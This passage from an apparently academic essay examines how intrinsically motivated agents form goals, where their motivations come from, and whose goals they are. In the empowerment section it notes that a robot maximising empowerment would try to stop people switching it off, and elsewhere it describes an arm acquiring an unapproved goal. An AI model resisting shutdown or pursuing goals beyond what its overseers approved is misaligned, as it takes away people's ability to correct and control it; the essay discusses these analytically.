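Goals from different generators are hard to compare by their codes, because a code of 0.7 in one autoencoder need not mean what it means in another. Researchers could instead apply every goal-achievement function to the same collection of recorded scenes. The overlap between two goals would be the number of scenes that count as a success for both, divided by the number that count as a success for at least one. If 40 scenes count as a success for goal A, 50 for goal B and 30 for both, the overlap is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. This measure excludes scenes that count as a failure for both goals. If it included them, two unrelated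 goals with 10 successes each in 1,000 scenes would agree on at least 98% of the scenes, because nearly every scene is a failure for both. Comparing the stored functions also avoids inferring goals from behaviour, which can fit several goals at once.

The collection of scenes would still reflect someone's judgement about which differences matter. Sigaud and colleagues' definition of open-ended learning similarly depends on a judgement, because it requires a process to keep producing elements that are novel from an observer's perspective.

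The analysis would then compare the overlap in goals between runs with different signals to the overlap between runs with the same signal. Suppose two novelty-seeking agents share 60% of their goals on average. If a novelty-seeking agent also shares 60% with a progress-seeking one, the signal has made no detectable difference. If they share only 20%, causal separation has failed for that generator. The fixed list should give complete overlap under every signal, which makes it a check on the method. The retrained autoencoder should show the largest effect if the feedback argument is right.

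Two additions would show how the signal acts. First, researchers could train each generator on images from an agent with a different signal. If the goals followed the images, the signal would be working through experience. If the goals still differed between signals when the images were identical, the signal would be acting on the learner. Second, researchers could swap the signals halfway through and see whether the goals converged, which would show whether early motivation has lasting effects.

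Several existing experiments change the motivation of an agent that has goals, but each leaves something mixed together:

| Experiment | What changed | Outcome measured | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues | Drives from a purpose, or novelty alone | Iterations needed | The drives also described the task |
| H-GRAIL | Whether the robot could choose to look for new goals, and from where | When the robot discovered each goal | The set-up offered only six goals |
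| MAGELLAN | The signal for selecting goals | Success at the goals | All the goals existed from the start |
| Absolute Zero | Whether the proposer trained on a reward | Benchmark scores | Pretraining and the prompt still supplied preferences |
| The island agents | Whether the prompt described a curious personality | Range of activities on a fixed list | Other prompts to act remained, and the list could miss new goals |

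H-GRAIL comes closest of the five to separating goal formation from motivation because its researchers recorded the discovery of goals. Its results are fairly good evidence that motivation affects *when* goals form, but with only six goals available, they can't show that it leads to different goals in the long run.

### Why a list of permitted goals isn't enough

If causal separation fails, a designer can't control an agent's future goals by controlling its present ones. The designer of the two arms approved two goals, "ball at the right edge" and "lamp on". After one round of learning, the arm that sought novelty could also pursue "lamp off", which nobody had approved and which could leave a person in the dark. The list limited the goals the arm practised at first, but its generator later learned to produce others.

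The designer could freeze the generator, but then the arm could form only the goals it can already generate, and open-ended learning would lose much of its point. Checking every new goal is slow if the agent forms thousands of them. A more practical approach, from the purpose framework, is to attach negative utility to a whole class of outcomes in the abstract space. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of a purpose not to harm living beings, which could protect species that the designer had never heard of and so could not have included in a list of forbidden goals.

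Such a rule depends on the function f that translates observations into the abstract space. A robot that recognises rotten fruit by its brown patches would throw away good bananas, however carefully its user had worded the purpose. The framework also allows robots to create their own missions, with new abstract spaces and utilities, as means to existing ones. The robot would then be learning part of the standard by which it judges its goals. Safety rules with absolute priority would help, but only with outcomes that f recognises as unsafe.

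The dialogue of Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues has a similar limit. The user confirms the purpose before the robot acts, but the robot discovers its particular goals later. A user who approved "sort the cylinders" has not approved every intermediate goal that the robot finds will reduce its drives.

Designers would therefore need to inspect the goals again each time they retrain the generator or change the motivational signal. Switching from novelty to learning progress, even if only to make practice more efficient, can change which goals an agent has, as it did for the two arms when it determined whether the lamp was a goal.

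## Where the motivations come from and whose goals result

Two robot arms at identical tables formed different goals because their designer gave one a progress signal and the other a novelty signal. The goals might seem to belong to the designer, who influenced them heavily even without writing them. We normally count the goals of people and animals as their own, so it helps to ask where their motivation comes from. Reinforcement learning theory doesn't answer this because, as *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto) points out, it leaves the source of rewards unspecified. One account traces motivation to evolution, and another to the regulation of the body.

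### Rewards shaped by evolution

In 2010, six years after the playroom experiment, Singh and colleagues asked what kind of reward evolution would favour. They distinguish reward from fitness. Fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it has eaten, while reward is the signal from which the agent learns along the way. The best reward function, r*, is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

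r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions that the agent could have, h is a life history, F(h) is its fitness and 𝔼 is the average over many lives. To estimate this average for one reward function r, a program draws an environment at random from a given distribution, lets the agent spend a whole life there learning from r, and records the fitness. It repeats this many times, does the same for other reward functions and keeps the one with the best average. R also includes a reward for fitness itself, so r* always does at least as well as that reward, and the interesting cases are those in which it does better.

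In one experiment, a simulated bird foraged in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, and the bird couldn't see it without standing on the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The reward was a weighted sum of two features. The first was 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square, so it rewarded variety. The averages over 200 environments were:

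| Reward | Weight on food | Weight on variety | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating nearly starved. It planned with a model that treated the bird's current view as complete information, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. Adding a reward for variety kept the bird moving through the corridors. With the best weights, an action the bird hadn't tried on its current square for ten steps earned 0.989 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, about six times the reward for a meal, although only meals counted towards fitness.

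In a second experiment, an agent could open two boxes that sometimes held food. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open than when both were shut. So the agent played with the boxes, and it had already learned to reach and open them when the food arrived.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. In their experiments, eating and opening boxes were both rewarding because rewarding them raised average fitness. Eating raised it immediately, while playing with the boxes raised it only later. They note that even sex only predicts evolutionary success, though more closely than childhood play does.

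Baldassarre distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivations more sharply because he also considers what each signal measures. On his account, an animal's extrinsic motivations monitor resources in its body or surroundings, whereas typical intrinsic motivations monitor what its brain has learned. The two views are compatible because signals can differ by degree in how directly they serve fitness and still differ in kind in what they measure. For example, the bird's reward for variety requires only a record of its past actions, while its reward for food requires it to eat.

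The experiments show that selecting rewards only by how many meals the bird eats can favour a reward for exploring. They don't show curiosity evolving from nothing, because the researchers put the variety feature into the bird's reward, expecting it to help, and the search only set its weight. Similar selection may happen to robots, since Baldassarre observes that people are more likely to reproduce a robot's design if the robot fulfils its user's goals.

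### Rewards from bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal quantities, such as temperature or blood sugar, around a set point. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and the set point, and reward as the reduction of that distance. For a single quantity h with set point h*, the simplest version is

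D(h) = |h* − h|

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 100 and its charge rises from 60 to 80. The drive falls from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the robot overcharged the battery from 100 to 110, the reward would be −10, because the charge would move away from the set point.

In this simple version, gaining 20 units of charge gives the same reward at any level below the set point. Keramati and Gutkin also allow the drive to rise more steeply as the distance from the set point grows. If the drive is the square of that distance, going from 60 to 80 gives a reward of 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, while going from 80 to 100 gives only 400. This matches the observation that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

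They prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set point over time, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the start and end points. A robot that let its charge fall from 60 to 10 and then raised it to 80 would receive −50 and then +70, the same total of 20 as if it had charged directly from 60 to 80. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the total for the detour falls to −50 + 0.9 × 70 = 13.

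A fixed set point can also lead to behaviour that no one specified. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to counteract the drop before it happened. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this kind of reward to agents based on deep neural networks.

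However, distance from a set point may be the wrong form for a need that has a lethal limit. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that such a need works more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. (The dogmas are the field's habits of modelling the environment instead of the agent, treating learning as a search for a solution and equating goals with reward.)

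For example, suppose a robot may accept at most a 10% risk of running its battery flat. A trip to a far room would reveal ten new objects at a risk of 20%, and a trip to a near room would reveal two at a risk of 5%. The robot has to choose the near room. Now suppose the robot first tosses a coin to decide whether to make the trip it has planned or stay on the charger. The far plan then carries a risk of 10% and reveals five objects on average, while the near plan reveals one, so the robot should prefer the far plan. Mixing the same safe option into both plans has reversed the preference. This violates independence, one of the conditions for the reward hypothesis, so no reward that the robot maximises on average can express the goal. A large penalty for a flat battery would come close, but the robot could still exceed the 10% limit if a trip revealed enough objects.

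### The enactive critique

Neither account traces motivation back to the agent itself. An engineer chooses the robot's set point, evolution produced the animal's, and a designer builds in the needs in the purpose framework. Hamidi and Deacon argue that an agent with an engineer's reward function has standards that are "borrowed, not generated". In their view, adding curiosity doesn't help because it replaces one human-designed objective with another.

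This criticism is close to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces minds to the way living things maintain themselves. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, ask how features of the world could matter to an artificial system itself and not only to its designer. They require *constitutive autonomy*, meaning that the system generates its own identity, as a cell does when it makes its own membrane and proteins. They also require *adaptivity*, meaning that the system regulates its interactions with its surroundings according to the limits within which it can survive. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, likewise defines the identity of a cognitive system by its autonomy, which allows the system to have norms.

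The battery-powered robot may satisfy the second requirement if it seeks the charger before its charge gets too low. But it fails the first, because its activity doesn't produce its body or set its charge limit. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, point out that a survival limit set from outside conflicts with constitutive autonomy. On this view, the robot pursues the goals "battery charged" and "lamp on" for someone else, even if it discovered the lamp by itself.

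One reply is that people didn't choose their drives either. Singh and colleagues review evidence that evolution built curiosity into animals. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays rewarding by itself, whereas a learned reward fades unless a primary reward, such as food, keeps following it. If a goal that came from an unchosen drive couldn't be one's own, a child who turned over a stone to see what was underneath would be pursuing evolution's goal. Few people would accept that, so the goals that result from a curiosity signal can't be the designer's just because the designer wrote the signal.

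The critics can answer that the origin of a system's drives doesn't matter, only what is at stake for the system now. The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom Froese and Ziemke draw, held that a living thing has to keep acting to continue existing. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, whereas a robot arm that fails to light the lamp gets a lower score and can resume where it stopped even after being switched off for a month. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that an organism's purposes are intrinsic because its activity helps to determine its own conditions of existence.

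Maintaining oneself requires more than continuing for a while. A candle flame draws up the wax that feeds it, but this uses up the conditions for its own existence. Hamidi and Deacon contrast such processes with the autogen, a hypothetical chemical system that combines two reactions. In the first, a set of molecules speed up each other's production, and in the second, molecules assemble into a container. The first reaction supplies the material for the container, which keeps the first reaction's molecules together. Either reaction would run down alone, but together they can rebuild the system after damage. The autogen can therefore succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having set it that task. Hamidi and Deacon don't claim that this is enough for human agency, and they haven't shown how such a process would work in a brain.

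Overeating gives the critics some support. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a bonus to the homeostatic reward, and their simulated animal then keeps its internal state beyond the set point. In a real animal, this can be harmful even though the reward is high, so the animal's rewards can be wrong by the standard of what its body needs. An arm with only a curiosity signal has no such standard apart from its reward, so if it watches the noise screen forever, it fails only by its designer's standards.

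But having something at stake doesn't determine whose goal it is. Gareth Wild's survival didn't depend on parking in every space at his supermarket, yet the goal was surely his own. A prisoner who digs a ditch at gunpoint has far more at stake, but getting the ditch dug is still the guard's goal. The critics may be right that a system needs a precarious existence before anything can matter to it, but they would still need something else to explain why some of its goals are its own and others aren't.

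### Could a robot have something at stake?

Guckelsberger and Salge consider whether empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives, could meet the enactive requirements. An agent with no empowerment can do nothing to restore itself. A switched-off robot is in this position even with a full battery, so empowerment tracks a robot's ability to keep itself going better than its energy level does. A robot that maintained its empowerment would also try to stop people from switching it off.

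But they acknowledge that maximising empowerment doesn't make a robot's existence precarious. Most robots don't have to repair themselves continually, and someone can usually turn them back on. The robot that resists its off switch behaves as if something were at stake for it, but perhaps only because an engineer wrote a formula that rewards such behaviour. Its resistance alone is therefore poor evidence that it has goals of its own in the enactive sense.

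Some enactivists look for self-maintenance in behaviour instead of in the body. Di Paolo asks whether habits could be autonomous identities beyond the organism, and *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses stable, self-sustaining patterns of interaction that could ground an artificial agent's values. Suppose a robot arm's tendency to pull a lever grows a little with each pull and decays between pulls. The habit survives only if the arm keeps pulling, so a jammed lever threatens it even if the arm is undamaged. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly explain error as a lack of coordination among an agent's goals and ways of acting, which they offer as an alternative to explaining norms by evolutionary selection.

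This would make it much easier for a robot to have goals of its own, possibly too easy. An engineer could write the rule for strengthening and decay in a few lines, and it would be odd if those lines turned a designer's goal into the arm's own. A network of habits that supported one another would be a better candidate, since the arm's history would then determine which habits survived.

### Agent57 and the edge of the agent

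Both sides distinguish what comes from the agent from what comes from outside it, so they need to know where the agent ends. That boundary can be hard to draw. For example, Colas and colleagues count Agent57 as autotelic only if the agent is taken to include the mechanism that sets its mix of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards.

Redrawing the agent's boundary can't by itself give Agent57 goals of its own, because the program and its behaviour stay the same. It is also debatable whether a setting such as "half curiosity, half game score" is a goal at all, because it specifies how to weigh two rewards but not an outcome to bring about. At most, the choice of how to weigh them is Agent57's own, since other people defined both rewards.

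Reinforcement learning doesn't usually count everything inside a machine or body as part of the agent. Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's reward signals come from inside its body, yet in the theory their source is counted as part of the agent's environment. They therefore divide the environment into an external part, such as the forest, and an internal part, which includes the animal's own reward system. By this convention, a person's curiosity also comes from outside the "agent", so if an outside source meant that Agent57's goals were not its own, the same would be true of people's goals.

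The enactive account has a clear advantage here because the autogen produces and repairs the container that forms its boundary, so an observer doesn't have to choose where to draw it. Agent57 doesn't produce a boundary in this way. For software, it is more informative to leave the boundary aside and ask which parts of each goal the designer fixed and which the system can change.

### Degrees of ownership

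Colas and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree in one respect, because they call an agent more advanced the more it learns about its goals rather than only how to reach them. Ownership of goals can also come in degrees. For any goal, one can ask who fixed the goal space, the signal that selects from it and the measure of success, and whether the agent can revise each of them.

| System | Goal space | Selection signal | Measure of success |
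|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that rolls a die | Designer's list; fixed | Designer's rule; fixed | Designer's formula; fixed |
| Agent57 | Mixtures of rewards that designers chose | Designers' mechanism | The chosen mixture, built from designers' signals |
| RIG with Skew-Fit | Learned from the agent's images; changes with retraining | Designers' weighting rule; fixed | Distance in a learned code; changes with the code |
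| GRAIL | Changes the robot has observed; grows | Designers' formula for progress; fixed | Match with a stored image; fixed once stored |
| Absolute Zero | Tasks the model writes, of three types that designers chose | Designers' reward formula; fixed | Python interpreter; fixed |
| Island agents | Whatever the model can describe and attempt; grows with its notes | Preferences from training; the notes can redirect them | Rules the agent writes; it can revise them |

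The middle column changes least. Several of these systems learn what their goals are about, and a few also learn how to measure success, but none of the first five can replace the rule that makes one goal more attractive than another. GRAIL can come to prefer a new sphere because it is making progress there, but it can't replace progress with novelty as the basis for its preferences. In this sense, the designer partly determines every goal GRAIL selects, including goals the designer never imagined.

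People are similar in some ways. In Singh and colleagues' model, the evolved reward function stays the same for life, and the agent learns only how to obtain the reward in its surroundings. A person can decide to read fewer detective stories, but they can't remove the curiosity that makes them want to know who did it. Hamidi and Deacon point to theories in which a process like natural selection acts on patterns of activity inside a single brain. They suggest that some of these patterns could be reward functions, so the selection signal itself could change within a lifetime. This is still speculation, and no robot described here works that way.

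A change to a goal should count as a revision only if the agent makes it because of how its goals have turned out. The meaning of a DIAYN skill can drift as the discriminator learns, but the agent isn't correcting anything. Agent 10 on the island, however, tightened its rules for juggling because some of the catches it had counted were not genuine. The program had prompted the agent to keep going, and training had shaped what it counted as cheating, but nobody had told it to check.

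Researchers could test for this kind of revision by giving agents a bad selection signal, such as one that favours the noise screen. An agent that can't revise the signal will keep choosing the screen. An agent with a larger share in its goals should notice that it has learned nothing from hundreds of attempts, and change the signal. It would need some standard for noticing this, which a designer may also have supplied. But people also judge their goals by standards they first learned from others, so the agent would need only the ability to use such a standard to judge the signal it was given.

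An agent can have something at stake without being able to revise its goals, and the reverse is also possible. A bacterium swimming towards sugar may die if it doesn't reach it, but it can't reconsider whether to want sugar. Agent 10 could rewrite the rules of juggling, but dropping the cube had no consequences for it.
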